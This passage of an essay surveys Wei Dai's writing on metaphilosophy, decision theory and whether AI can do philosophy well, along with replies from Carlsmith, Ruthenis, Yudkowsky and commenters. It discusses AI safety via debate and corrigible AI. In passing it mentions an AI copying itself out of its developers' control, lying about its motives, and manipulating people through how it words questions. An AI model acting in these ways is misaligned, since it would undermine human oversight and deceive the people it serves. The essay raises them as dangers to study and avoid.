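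Vanessa Kosoy disputed this pessimistic view. She works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses are too coarse to assign a probability to everything, and she believes that all seven problems reduce to two within it. The first is an awkward feature of her own theory. One way to accept it is to say that experiences worse than death don't matter, but she dislikes this option. The second is an unfinished model of bargaining in which each agent starts by demanding its best outcome and gradually lowers its demands. In a three-way prisoner's dilemma, three identical agents of this kind all cooperate, but if the agents differ, one may defect while the others cooperate, or all may defect. While explaining this, she found that some of her earlier claims about the model were wrong and withdrew them. She still thinks the intuition behind updateless decision theory is largely sound,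 even if none of the early attempts to formalise it was.

Dai was not persuaded. In his experience, an approach to a philosophical problem can seem close to a final solution, and then new problems appear. He also found it unsatisfying that the outcome of the bargaining depends on the agents' priors if the choice of prior is arbitrary. Kosoy replied that different priors do well in different worlds, so none can be uniquely correct. That may well be true, but it means giving up the hope that made the universal prior attractive.

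In 2019, Dai already doubted that people would definitively solve decision theory in the foreseeable future. *On the purposes of decision theory research* explains why he kept working on it anyway. He hoped to learn about the nature of rationality and philosophy, including how people make progress in decision theory, if they do. He also found the subject more tractable than questions such as whether a physical system is having a good or a bad experience, because a decision theory has to solve so many problems at once that clear progress should be easy to recognise. He conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years counted against this.

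Dai expected no definitive solution because nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and any proposed definition might itself be flawed. People can only keep searching for flaws, and failing to find any doesn't prove that there are none. Dai therefore preferred to make sure that a very capable AI could find and fix such flaws in itself. A commenter objected that a method for doing this would itself be a solution to decision theory. Dai agreed that it would lead to one, and compared the task to factoring a large number, where looking for an algorithm is much easier than looking for the factors.

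The comparison is only partly reassuring, because we can check a factoring algorithm's answers by multiplying the factors together, and we have no similar check for philosophical answers. Dai guessed, in reply to the worry that a method for doing philosophy might also contain undetected flaws, that philosophical method is more forgiving. He thought that people's natural way of making decisions doesn't seem to lead them to the right decision theory, but that their natural way of doing philosophy might be good enough to correct itself. The history from Pascal to counterfactual mugging gives this guess some support, since people kept finding faults in theories that had satisfied their predecessors, but it can't show whether the corrections are heading towards a right answer.

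## Models of how philosophical reasoning works

Dai's guess that people's natural way of doing philosophy can correct itself is hard to assess without a description of how people do philosophy. His February 2019 post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* offers several partial, overlapping descriptions. None is a theory of philosophy, but each explains something, and a few are specific enough to test.

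### Confusing questions and unfamiliar cases

Dai defines philosophy as work on confusing questions that have no established method. This explains why subjects as different as free will and Newcomb's problem are studied in the same university department. But because the definition is based on what philosophy lacks, it doesn't explain how anyone answers such questions or why there is no established method for them.

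A commenter on the post suggested that philosophers rely on intuitions because they have found nothing to replace them with, not because they think intuitions especially reliable. On this account, experiments can't settle philosophical questions, because philosophers are asking what the results mean. Mathematics can't either, because we accept its axioms by intuition. Philosophers have tried logic, the theory of knowledge and the theory of what exists as foundations for everything else, but these subjects depend on one another. For example, what a mind can know depends on what exists, and our opinion of what exists depends on what we can know.

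Dai's explanation is that a question confuses us when it lies outside the cases we learned from. Examples include whether it is worse to torture one person for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye, and whether insects or programs that learn from rewards matter morally. A machine learning system tends to apply its training to unfamiliar inputs anyway, with more or less random results, whereas people sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar, feel confused and stop to think.

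The word "sometimes" is necessary because, if Newcomb's problem has a right answer, about half of the people Nozick asked were wrong without feeling confused. The model also fits some problems better than others. It fits free will less well, since ordinary cases can raise that problem. We hold people responsible for their choices every day.

One commenter thought that confusion needs no special faculty, because a Bayesian agent has something like it whenever new evidence makes its beliefs more spread out, which is a good time to explore. The commenter's example was a coin that lands heads a thousand times and then tails. Suppose the agent starts out equally confident that the coin always lands heads and that it has some fixed chance of heads, with every value equally likely. After a thousand heads, the agent is 99.9% sure that the coin always lands heads, and it gives tails on the next toss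 a chance of about one in a million. When the coin lands tails, the agent rules out the first hypothesis, and its estimate of the chance of another tails rises to about one in 500.

This is a good account of surprise, but the agent knew from the start what the possibilities were and what each implied, and only had to shift its confidence between them. The player in Newcomb's problem receives no surprising evidence. They know how the predictor works and what the boxes may hold, but are confused about which calculation to make. Another commenter suggests that when a pattern looks too complicated, people suspect they have treated two variables as one and try to separate them. This fits Newcomb's problem better. Decision theorists did this when they realised that one symbol in the formula for expected utility had been standing for two different probabilities.

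### A slow method for finding faster ones

Dai suggests that philosophy may also be a fully general way of solving problems, since we seem to have no reason to think otherwise. Its great drawback is that it is slow. One person working alone has little chance of becoming justifiably confident about many philosophical problems in a lifetime, and humanity has worked on some of them for thousands of years. This slowness would explain why people still go wrong in unfamiliar situations despite having a general method for handling them.

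The claim of full generality is weakly supported. Having no reason to think a method is limited gives us little reason to think it is unlimited, and we would also expect thousands of years without an answer if the method could never produce one.

Several commenters doubted that philosophy produces answers at all. One said that philosophy is good at asking questions and at finding manageable parts of big questions for a science to study, but terrible at answering questions itself. In this view, thought experiments such as John Searle's Chinese room, about whether a system that manipulates symbols understands them, are excellent questions with unsatisfactory answers. Others replied that philosophers propose answers all the time and only fail to convince one another, or that physics is itself a part of philosophy that became a separate field.

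Part of this disagreement is about who gets credit for answering philosophical questions. The sceptic conceded that philosophers invented truth tables, which show when a compound statement is true, but explained that they were polymaths who could both pose a question and answer it. If anyone who answers a philosophical question counts as doing something other than philosophy, the objection is true by definition. It does describe some subjects well, such as psychology, but no science has answered the question of whether insects matter morally.

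If philosophy is slow, it makes sense to use it to find faster methods instead of solving problems one by one. Dai thinks people have repeatedly used philosophy this way, to work out how to do science, do mathematics and make decisions, and that they could now use it to work out how to do philosophy.

One commenter compared this to a person who can't understand mathematics and offers to work on metamathematics instead. Another argued that people can usually do something before they can explain the method. Programming a robot to walk is harder than walking, and explaining how a reasoner could have discovered electricity is harder than discovering it. If we knew that some computation would solve a philosophical problem, we would already know a lot about the problem. In this commenter's most hopeful scenario, philosophers first solve many problems, then notice that a few techniques produced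 most of the solutions, and finally find reasons to trust those techniques on new problems.

Dai answered that people can already do philosophy, just as they can already walk, and that a general class of problems may be easier to understand than a particular problem in it. For example, an AI with a good decision theory could solve a complicated decision problem that its programmers didn't understand. But nobody has such a theory yet, and history mostly supports the critic, since mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before logicians defined exactly what a proof is.

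### Debates and proofs

From the outside, philosophy looks like an endless debate in which people propose ideas, others object, and others object to the objections, while everyone tries to judge who is ahead. Dai thinks computational complexity may explain this. Complexity theorists study how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve different kinds of problem.

Some questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. It may take hours to find out whether a large sudoku has a solution, but anyone can check a completed grid in minutes. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Dai places mathematics in this class. A proof may take a long time to find, but once found it settles the question, apart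 from perhaps another round or two in which people find and repair gaps.

Other questions don't seem to have such a certificate. Suppose someone says that White can force a win in a board game. White's first move proves nothing, because White also needs a good answer to every reply. The claim has the form

$$\exists x_1\, \forall y_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall y_2 \ldots\; H(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots) = 1$$

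This means that White has a move $x_1$ such that, for every reply $y_1$, White has a move $x_2$, and so on, until a quick check $H$ confirms that White has won. NP covers the questions that need a single $\exists$. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" gives a higher level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of alternations can grow with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

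*AI safety via debate* (2018) applies this to the supervision of AI. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human decides which of them is right. If a fast program replaces the human, judging a single answer covers the problems in NP, and judging a debate that may grow longer with the question covers those in PSPACE. For example, a game with ten possible moves on each of twenty turns can go in 10²⁰ ways, far too many for the judge to examine. The debaters play out only one of them, and the judge only has to see how it ends, because a debater who is right about who can win has an answer to anything the opponent tries. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge can decide by inspecting a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. That logarithm is about 20 for a question a million bits long.

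Dai goes further and suggests that no fixed number of rounds may be enough for all philosophical problems. No fixed number is enough for all board games either, since bigger boards need longer games, but everyone can see who won when a game ends. Philosophical debates have no last move, and nobody has a check $H$ to apply to them. One commenter explained that mathematicians can break a proof into steps that anyone can check, whereas any step in a philosophical argument may fall to an objection nobody has thought of yet, and that objection may fall to another. The missing check seems to matter more than the number of rounds. If judges could reliably tell when an argument had failed, long debates might take them little time. Since they can't, they often still have to guess after another round.

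A critic of this comparison replied that the purpose of philosophy is to find methods, so it need not be as hard as the hardest problem those methods can solve. Dai's inference does hold for the whole process of finding a method and applying it, but finding the method might still be the easy part, which would be encouraging for metaphilosophy.

### A machine that may change its answer

An ordinary program prints its answer and stops. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a more general Turing machine that can edit its earlier output. It can solve a problem without ever stopping, as long as it changes its output only finitely many times and the final output is correct.

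Take Turing's question of whether a given program will eventually stop, known as the halting problem. If an ordinary program could always answer it, a mischievous programmer could write a second program that asks the first what the second will do, and then does the opposite. But a machine that may revise its output can proceed like this:

1. Print "does not halt".
2. Run the given program one step at a time.
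3. If the program stops, replace the output with "halts".

If the program never stops, the machine's output is right from the start. If the program stops after a million steps, the output is wrong until then and right afterward, so the machine always reaches the right answer after at most one correction. *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis* also uses the halting problem to show that machines of this kind can do more than ordinary ones.

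Nobody watching the machine can tell when it has finished. If the output is "does not halt" after a billion steps, the program may still stop on the next one. There can't be a general formula for how long to wait, because an ordinary computer could then wait that long and read off the answer, which would contradict Turing's proof. In this example, an output of "halts" is final. But if the question is how many of ten programs halt, the machine starts at zero and may correct itself up to ten times. An output of four could last for a century before it becomes five.

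Dai thinks philosophy is a lot like this, in that people keep changing their minds in response to new arguments and never know whether they have reached the right answer. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief stood for 2,300 years, by one commenter's count, until Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963. Someone who checked in 1960 would have found a very stable but wrong answer.

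Because we know how the halting machine works, we can prove that it reaches the right answer. Nobody has a comparable proof for human philosophy, which might settle on a wrong answer or never settle at all. Schmidhuber also proves a generalisation of Turing's result: no machine, even one that may revise its output, can end up right in every case about whether a revising program's output will settle. If some machine could, one could write a program that keeps changing its output while the machine predicts that it will settle, and leaves its output alone while the machine predicts that it won't. Whichever prediction the machine ended up with would be wrong. So if philosophers are like revising machines, there may be no general way to find out which of their inquiries will end. This doesn't rule out a proof about one particular way of doing philosophy, like the proof about the halting machine.

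It also matters whether unfinished answers are useful. *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis* mentions programs that print better and better approximations to a number, so that a user can take the first few digits without waiting for the rest. Decision theory has been a bit like this. Theorists disagreed about Newcomb's problem, but their advice about insurance stayed the same. In ethics, though, the corrections have sometimes been enormous, as when people stopped believing that slavery was acceptable.

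### Ideas, judgments and a hidden state

Dai also proposes a more concrete model, in which a philosopher does three things. They propose ideas and arguments, evaluate them, and undergo changes that affect how they do both in future. One can write this as

$$a_t \sim A(s_t), \qquad v_t = B(a_t, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = C(s_t, a_t, v_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the philosopher's hidden state at time $t$, $a_t$ is an argument that comes to mind in that state, $v_t$ is their verdict on it, and $C$ gives their next state.

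Suppose a philosopher decides that the case of the stopped clock refutes the definition of knowledge. From then on, she looks for lucky accidents when she tests other definitions, and is more skeptical of definitions that ignore luck. In her next article, she will give her verdict on the clock but won't describe how the case changed the way she evaluates definitions. Two philosophers could therefore publish the same arguments and still react differently to the next problem. This is why Dai doubts that an AI could learn to do philosophy just by imitating what philosophers write.

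The model also implies that the order in which people hear arguments affects how they judge them. A person who first hears a powerful argument for a view may judge the objections more harshly than someone who hears the objections first. Such differences do little harm if they fade as people hear more arguments, but if they grow, two equally careful people can end up with very different views.

The model is too broad to describe philosophy in particular, since chess players and chemists also propose ideas, evaluate them and learn from the results. But a chess player starts to lose games when their judgment gets worse, while a philosopher in the same position may just become more confident. To distinguish philosophy from chess, the model would need to specify what, if anything, corrects errors in $B$.

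### Reflective equilibrium

Joe Carlsmith's answer, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is that cases and principles check each other. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, agrees with Dai that philosophy is closely tied to unfamiliar cases. He compares our intuitions and practices to training data for a concept. They cover a limited range of cases, and beyond that range we become unsure how the concept applies. Philosophers try to extend the concept by seeking reflective equilibrium. They give each intuition real but limited weight, and also value principles that are simple or appealing in themselves. This can overturn familiar judgments as well as extend them, as when someone who has always eaten meat decides that it is wrong.

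This account fills in much of what Dai's model leaves out about evaluation. It explains less about where new principles come from, and it leaves open which judgments to start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* contrasts two answers to that last question. David Lewis wanted to bring all our opinions into equilibrium, including those we can't help holding when we aren't doing philosophy. The mainstream view follows John Rawls, who admitted only considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and nothing is likely to distort their thinking.

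Unfamiliar cases are a problem for both. *reflective equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, argues that we are not justified in starting from judgments about unfamiliar situations unless we have inferred them from something else. But if we leave those judgments out, we have to extend the concept from familiar cases alone, and several principles may fit those equally well. For example, ordinary cases of survival fit both the principle that a person survives if their body does and the principle that a person survives if their memories do.

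*How to not do decision theory backwards*, a post from March 2026, makes a more general objection to relying on judgments about cases. It argues that people often start with a verdict, such as that one should take a certain action, and use it to justify a theory of how to decide, when the theory was supposed to provide the reasons for the verdict. On this view, reflective equilibrium only hides the mistake in a more elaborate procedure. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends the method against the related complaint that it doesn't determine which principles to choose. It replies that the complaint wrongly assumes principles can be chosen without depending on anybody's judgment.

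Critics of relying on intuitions about cases are right that, in Newcomb's problem, "I would feel silly leaving with $1,000" is a poor reason to accept a theory of rational choice. But a critic who rejects all such verdicts must rely on the appeal of abstract principles, such as that a choice can't affect what is already in the box, and finding a principle appealing is also a judgment. The critic needs an argument that judgments about principles are more trustworthy than judgments about cases, since both have misled people in decision theory.

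### Philosophy as the search for better concepts

Thane Ruthenis tried to define philosophical reasoning formally in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which won a prize in the 2024 competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. According to Ruthenis, philosophers look for an ontology, meaning a small set of concepts that sums up some part of the world well enough to make accurate predictions. A good ontology has to work for nearly every case in its domain. Phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning materials released, failed this test. It needed a positive weight to explain why some materials got lighter when they burned, and a negative weight to explain why metals got heavier.

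The formal version uses an idea of the AI researcher John Wentworth. Let $L_1, L_2, \ldots$ be detailed facts about a system, and let $H$ be a summary. $H$ is a good summary if, once you know it, the other details tell you almost nothing more about any one of them:

$$P(L_i \mid H,\, L \setminus L_i) \approx P(L_i \mid H)$$

Here $L \setminus L_i$ means all the details except $L_i$. For example, suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. You draw a coin and toss it twice. The chance of heads on the second toss starts at 50%, but rises to 82% if the first toss lands heads. Once you know which kind of coin you drew, neither toss gives you any more information about the other, so the kind of coin is the $H$ for this system. In Ruthenis's example, the details are fragments of a spinning gear, and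 $H$ includes the gear's speed and material.

Most thinking, however clever, uses concepts that people already have. An engineer working out how an asteroid impact would affect the weather moves between details and summaries, but the summaries already exist. Ruthenis counts only the discovery of a new $H$ as philosophical reasoning, a distinction similar to Thomas Kuhn's between scientific revolutions and normal science. By this definition, many sciences include philosophical reasoning. Philosophy as a discipline is the special case in which people look for concepts that divide up the world as a whole. On this view, solved problems leave philosophy because good concepts separate a domain from everything else, so specialists can study it separately.

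The definition is incomplete in ways that Ruthenis acknowledges. It doesn't specify how to choose the details, such as how one knows to put only trees in a collection of trees. It also doesn't specify how people find $H$. They seem to generate possibilities half at random and discard the bad ones, but they must also have shortcuts, or they would never make progress. Ruthenis also claims that disagreement over $H$ is a sign that nobody has the right one. This is more doubtful, since geologists argued about continental drift for decades even though one side was largely right.

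Decision theory fits the definition only in part. The discovery that expected utility can be calculated with two kinds of probability looks like an improvement in concepts. But one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem now share those concepts and still disagree about what to do, and a better summary of the boxes will not settle which probability should guide the choice.

Ethics has the same problem. Ruthenis thinks that people learn many value judgments without being able to see what produces them. To find out whether stealing feels bad because it is unfair or because you might get caught, you can imagine a theft that nobody could discover. You can then look for a general value behind several particular ones. If you dislike stealing, killing and making people cry, perhaps you don't want to hurt people. In principle, you could also summarise the values of a society or of humanity, but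 somebody has to decide which judgments to include, such as whether to count those of violent criminals. Ruthenis treats this as a choice of data, after which the work is purely descriptive, but many moral disputes are mostly about which judgments should count.

### Is there one correct way to do philosophy?

Wentworth also hypothesises that the best concepts are facts about the world, so any efficient mind would arrive at roughly the same ones, whatever its goals. Ruthenis cites evidence that different neural networks learn similar concepts. If this convergence extended to all of philosophy, we could expect a capable AI to do philosophy much as we do. But two networks that both learn to recognise trees may still differ on when persuasion becomes manipulation.

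Carlsmith suspects that parts of good philosophy are particular to humans, so he writes of "human-like philosophy", the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is objectively correct. For example, people with different values will disagree about whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments, but so may people who start with the same values and refine them differently. Perhaps no way of refining them is correct. If so, teaching an AI philosophy would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it physics. We might still care a lot that the AI refines values in our way, even though our way is complicated and we don't understand it very well.

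He extends this beyond ethics. When science changes our picture of the world, there may be no true answer about whether an old concept still applies, only a fact about whether we are inclined to keep using it. If so, a traveller who is scanned, destroyed and rebuilt by a machine may have survived only in the sense that people would still call the result the same person. The boundary between a concept and a way of extending it is also blurred. For example, two philosophers who disagree about whether an odd remark was honest may have started with different ideas of honesty, or may have refined the same idea differently.

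In a January 2026 comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai objected that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree, even within a single tradition. He argued that developers would have to impose their own tradition on others, reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or find some compromise, and he found none of these acceptable. Carlsmith already notes in the essay that people differ, and compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should learn to that of whose wishes it should serve. Dai also assumes that philosophical questions have correct answers. If they don't, the traditions are merely different, but somebody still has to choose among them.

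In an earlier post, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Dai treats decision theory and ethics differently. He thinks that there are probably facts about what is rational, but is unsure whether there are facts about what to value. He lists six possibilities:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most civilisations that spread across galaxies discover them and come to share similar preferences.
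2. Such facts exist, and most intelligent beings can discover them and feel their pull, but only with part of their minds. Their final values are a compromise between these shared moral values and personal ones.
3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague moral intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There are no facts of that kind either. People can only think about what they want until they make up their minds, but each person's reflection leads to a stable result.
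5. Reflection doesn't lead to a stable result. It depends on such things as whether you had a cup of coffee first, or which argument you heard before which. There are still facts about what is rational, so an agent that is already rational can have real values.
6. There are no facts about what anyone should value or do, including facts about what is rational.

One commenter complained that none of Dai's six options is testable and that he had picked them from countless others. Another, with professional training in the subject, couldn't think of any significantly different ones. A third suggested that there might be facts about what humans should value but none that apply to all intelligent beings. Dai considered this a subdivision of his list, but it is close to the possibility that worries Carlsmith.

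These possibilities have different consequences for handing philosophical work to an AI. If there are facts about what everyone should value, a sufficiently good reasoner from any background could in principle correct our mistakes. If each person's reflection leads to a stable result specific to that person, the AI needs to learn how that person reflects. If the result depends on the order in which a person considers the arguments, whoever chooses the order partly determines the resulting values. This last possibility is easy to imagine under Dai's three-part model, in which each argument changes how a person judges the next.

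Dai gives an example of how there could be no facts about rationality, in which no decision theory does best in every situation and people have no agreed way to decide which is best overall. A commenter pointed him to work by Joar Skalse, who argues that for any decision theory, one can construct a problem on which some other theory does better. In a crude version, someone gives a million dollars to everyone except those who follow the theory. Such problems rule out a theory that is never beaten, but not one that does best across the situations an agent is likely to meet. Identifying that theory would require estimating how likely each situation is, which brings back the problem of choosing a prior.

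*How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?*, a post from November 2025, questions whether Dai can separate the two subjects so cleanly. It imagines two AIs that decide, for different reasons, against occupying many star systems. One reasons about acausal trade, a kind of bargain between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other. Its restraint looks like a moral principle but comes from decision theory. The Sleeping Beauty problem shows the reverse, because the updateless account turns a disagreement about probability into a difference in what people care about. If such cases are common, doubts about objective values will also apply to decision theory.

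Some ways of doing philosophy may be better than others even if no single way is correct. The sceptic who commented on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* compared philosophy to the algorithms that train neural networks, none of which is best for every network, though some are clearly better than others for the problems people have. Another commenter replied that deciding which problems people care about already takes some philosophy. That objection is fair, but it is a bigger problem for ethics than for decision theory. Nearly everybody wants to avoid bets that are certain to lose money, which is enough to reject some decision theories. In ethics, people who disagree about animals may also disagree about what a good answer would have to achieve.

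Dai has written that some of these problems seem to require a breakthrough, an account of the right way to reflect on values so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Such an account would have to be both correct and universally accepted, but people can reject a correct account or agree on a mistaken one. If there is no right way to reflect, people could at most agree on a way of doing philosophy, much as they agree on a constitution.

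## The argument for having AI do philosophy

People have usually been able to leave philosophical questions open. Courts, for example, sentence thieves without a theory of free will. Dai expects powerful AI to make this much harder. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he sums up reasoning that he had been pressing for years. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. A good long-term future depends on right answers to many hard philosophical questions.
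2. Humans are unlikely to find those answers before powerful AI arrives.
3. Some of the choices that people or AIs make after that may be irreversible.
4. Therefore, either AI must help to answer the questions reliably, or the choices must wait.

Settling space is the clearest example of a choice that is hard to undo. Suppose people send out probes at 99% of the speed of light, with instructions to build as many happy digital minds as possible. If somebody shows a century later that such minds can't be happy, a message telling the probes to stop will take 9,900 years to reach them.

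### Five routes

Dai at first saw three ways AI could go right despite these difficulties. Others later suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic.

| Route | Who does the philosophy |
|---|---|
| Solve all the important problems in advance and program in the answers | Humans |
| Solve metaphilosophy and program in the method | AI |
| Have AI learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or consult simulated humans | AI, or the simulated humans |
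| Stop technological progress after AI but before settling space, for a long reflection | Humans, perhaps with AI's help |
| Build corrigible AI and rely on users who care about philosophy | Humans, with AI protecting and helping them |

The corrigible route works only if enough users care about getting philosophy right, their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have the answers, and ignorance doesn't cause a disaster in the meantime. Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong on every route, given human weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of getting everyone to cooperate.

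A commenter called Shmi described this as an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had only listed the routes he and others could think of, but that if people work on a problem for some time and every approach looks hard, that is evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi agreed, but gave a counterexample from physics. Soviet physicists rejected a whole approach to particle physics for years because of a mathematical flaw. That approach went on to produce the most precise theory in physics, and the flaw is still there. AI researchers might likewise do well enough without settling the philosophy. However, physicists knew their flawed theory worked because they could compare its predictions with measurements, and philosophers have no such test.

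### Why Dai preferred a method to a list of answers

*Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) explains more fully than Dai's 2010 post why he prefers metaphilosophy. It is about an AI that would take control of the universe and use its resources nearly as well as possible. Such an AI would need a complete moral philosophy to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, and moral philosophy depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. It would also need the right decision theory and theory of knowledge, or it might keep making the same mistakes forever.

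In one design, which Dai calls normative AI, the builders work out the answers to all philosophical problems and write them into the program. Philosophers have made slow progress so far, and the builders would have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe. Dai could foresee some of these problems, such as how an agent should decide when others can copy it, but he had no way to know what he was missing. A general method for doing philosophy could also deal with problems that nobody had foreseen.

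A black-box metaphilosophical AI would consult the minds of human philosophers without its builders understanding what those philosophers do, which would make it hard to debug. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed such a design, and Dai worried that the AI would need superhuman power before it could work out what the philosophers would conclude. The builders couldn't safely test it beforehand, and it was unclear what would stop it from causing a disaster while it was powerful but still philosophically ignorant.

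Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, thought this was manageable. He suggested that the builders define the AI's goal as whatever a team of emulated human researchers would eventually decide. The AI would protect that definition even before it knew what the definition implied. Engineers could test the emulated researchers separately from the AI. Dai answered that AI loosely inspired by the brain would probably arrive before faithful emulations of people, so a project that waited for the emulations would finish too late.

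That left white-box metaphilosophical AI, whose builders would understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai called this perhaps the most promising approach, though he had little evidence for it. There was no visible progress on metaphilosophy, but few people had tried to solve it, so there was no strong evidence that it was beyond human ability. Relying on a single method also concentrates the risk, because a flaw in the method could spoil every answer the AI gives, while a wrong answer about whether insects matter would harm only insects.

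In 2013, Dai recommended making humans smarter before building such an AI. He considered embryo selection and human cloning ordinary scientific problems, which people are fairly good at solving and don't have to get right on the first attempt.

### Asking what we would want

The idea of giving an AI a procedure instead of answers is older than Dai's posts. *Indirect normativity*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as any attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early proposal of this kind.

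*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does what he said but doesn't help him, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this better-informed wish Fred's volition. He then extends the idea to harder cases, where the AI has to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together. The AI would act on the wishes that cohere across humanity and leave options open where they don't.

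Yudkowsky has informal measures for three ways the extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict one another. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Large values of any of these should make the AI more cautious about making things happen than about preventing them. Suppose our distant descendants have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

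Yudkowsky wanted to leave room for moral growth, since slavery once seemed normal and some of our own customs may be as bad. He therefore meant the procedure only as a starting point. It would work out what kind of AI people's extrapolated selves would want, and might then replace itself with something quite different or shut down.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also values this room for growth. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an alternative called moral rightness, in which people tell the AI to do what is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to work out what that is. Bostrom had argued earlier, in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. A related rule of thumb, the *principle of epistemic deference*, is that humanity should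 defer to a superintelligence wherever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true.

These proposals give AI different jobs. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI predicts what improved humans would conclude, which it could do even if there are no moral facts. An AI told to do what is right has nothing to find if there are no moral facts, but if there are, it could discover some that no improved human would accept.

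Either way, the builders still have to do some philosophy. They must define what it means for Fred to know more and decide the order in which he hears the arguments. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones. He also relies on the improved humans to be good at philosophy. Dai's white-box approach would require the builders to understand what makes a line of reasoning good. This is harder, but it would give them a way to check the result.

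### How many answers does a good future need?

The commenter William_S questioned the first premise of Dai's argument, suggesting that the best possible future may require very difficult philosophy but a pretty good one does not. In that pretty good future, the descendants of humans simply live happy lives.

Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of getting lucky in this way. He thought such a future might miss, among other things, the chance to influence universes larger or richer than ours, though this may turn out to be impossible or not worth doing. But he thought it unwise to rely on luck when trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe. William_S then accepted that humanity risked losing a lot of value and should put more effort into philosophy, but not that a pretty good future was doomed without great philosophical progress.

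Much of the value that Dai fears losing depends on controversial views about the size of reality and about how much better a vast good future is than a modest one. A person who rejects those views needs fewer philosophical questions answered. Under Dai's 2013 post, another commenter wanted an AI that would improve life on Earth and leave the rest of the universe for people to settle later if they chose. Dai asked how such an AI would prevent private simulations of hell or a wasteful race to grab resources. The commenter replied that the AI would need power only over people, not over the whole universe. That answers the question about power, but the AI would still have to know which simulations contain someone who suffers.

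The second premise would fail if AI or science made the questions easier in time. One commenter on Dai's 2019 post gave two early examples. Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, and Daniel Dennett used a simple computer simulation called Life to think about free will. Another commenter replied that these had made existing ideas clearer to more people without resolving the underlying issues. A third hoped that evolutionary psychology would turn ethics into a science, but conceded that evolutionary explanations are much easier to invent than to test. Even with a well-tested explanation of why they feel disgust at some act, people would still have to decide whether to trust the feeling.

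### Taking the next steps well

Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably needs right answers about consciousness, decision theory and the nature of ethics. But he thinks nobody has to solve these problems now, or even "meta-solve" them by becoming confident about which procedure would lead to the answers. In his view, we need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, as humanity has always had to do. He thinks some writers on alignment have confused making AI safe with settling the whole future in advance.

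Part of his case is that philosophical mistakes are common but rarely catastrophic. People disagree about whether a fetus is a person, so some of them must be wrong, yet society continues to function. A mistake is catastrophic only if it permanently puts us on the wrong path. Cases that are hard to classify may also matter less. If you value life and find a self-copying pattern in a computer, there may be no answer about whether it is alive, and whatever makes the case doubtful may also make you care less about it.

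It also takes no subtle theory to recognise the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone, copying itself out of its developers' control or lying about its motives. Carlsmith therefore suggests first building AIs that avoid such behaviour, then using them to help with harder philosophical problems. When the AIs are unsure, they can often ask us.

Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. A very capable AI could predict how people would react to almost anything it said, so it would constantly face questions about what counts as manipulating them. It couldn't always ask them, because the situation might be too complicated for a human to understand or there might not be time. Worse, the AI might know that a person would say yes to one wording of a question and no to another, so choosing the wording would amount to choosing the answer. People can't leave this problem until AIs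 have helped with the rest of philosophy, because the AIs they use for that work could already manipulate them.

Carlsmith's argument is a good reply to the demand for a complete solution, and it makes the urgent part of the task much smaller. It is weaker as a reply to Dai's third premise. Earlier generations could take one step at a time partly because nobody could make their mistakes permanent. Carlsmith himself says that early decisions about space and world government after general AI arrives could cause lasting errors.

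### Corrigible AI and careful overseers

In February 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah planned to write in his newsletter's summary of Dai's post that he was most optimistic about the corrigible route and expected it to "just work". He reasoned that if AIs accept correction and enough overseers care about the philosophical questions, the overseers will eventually answer them.

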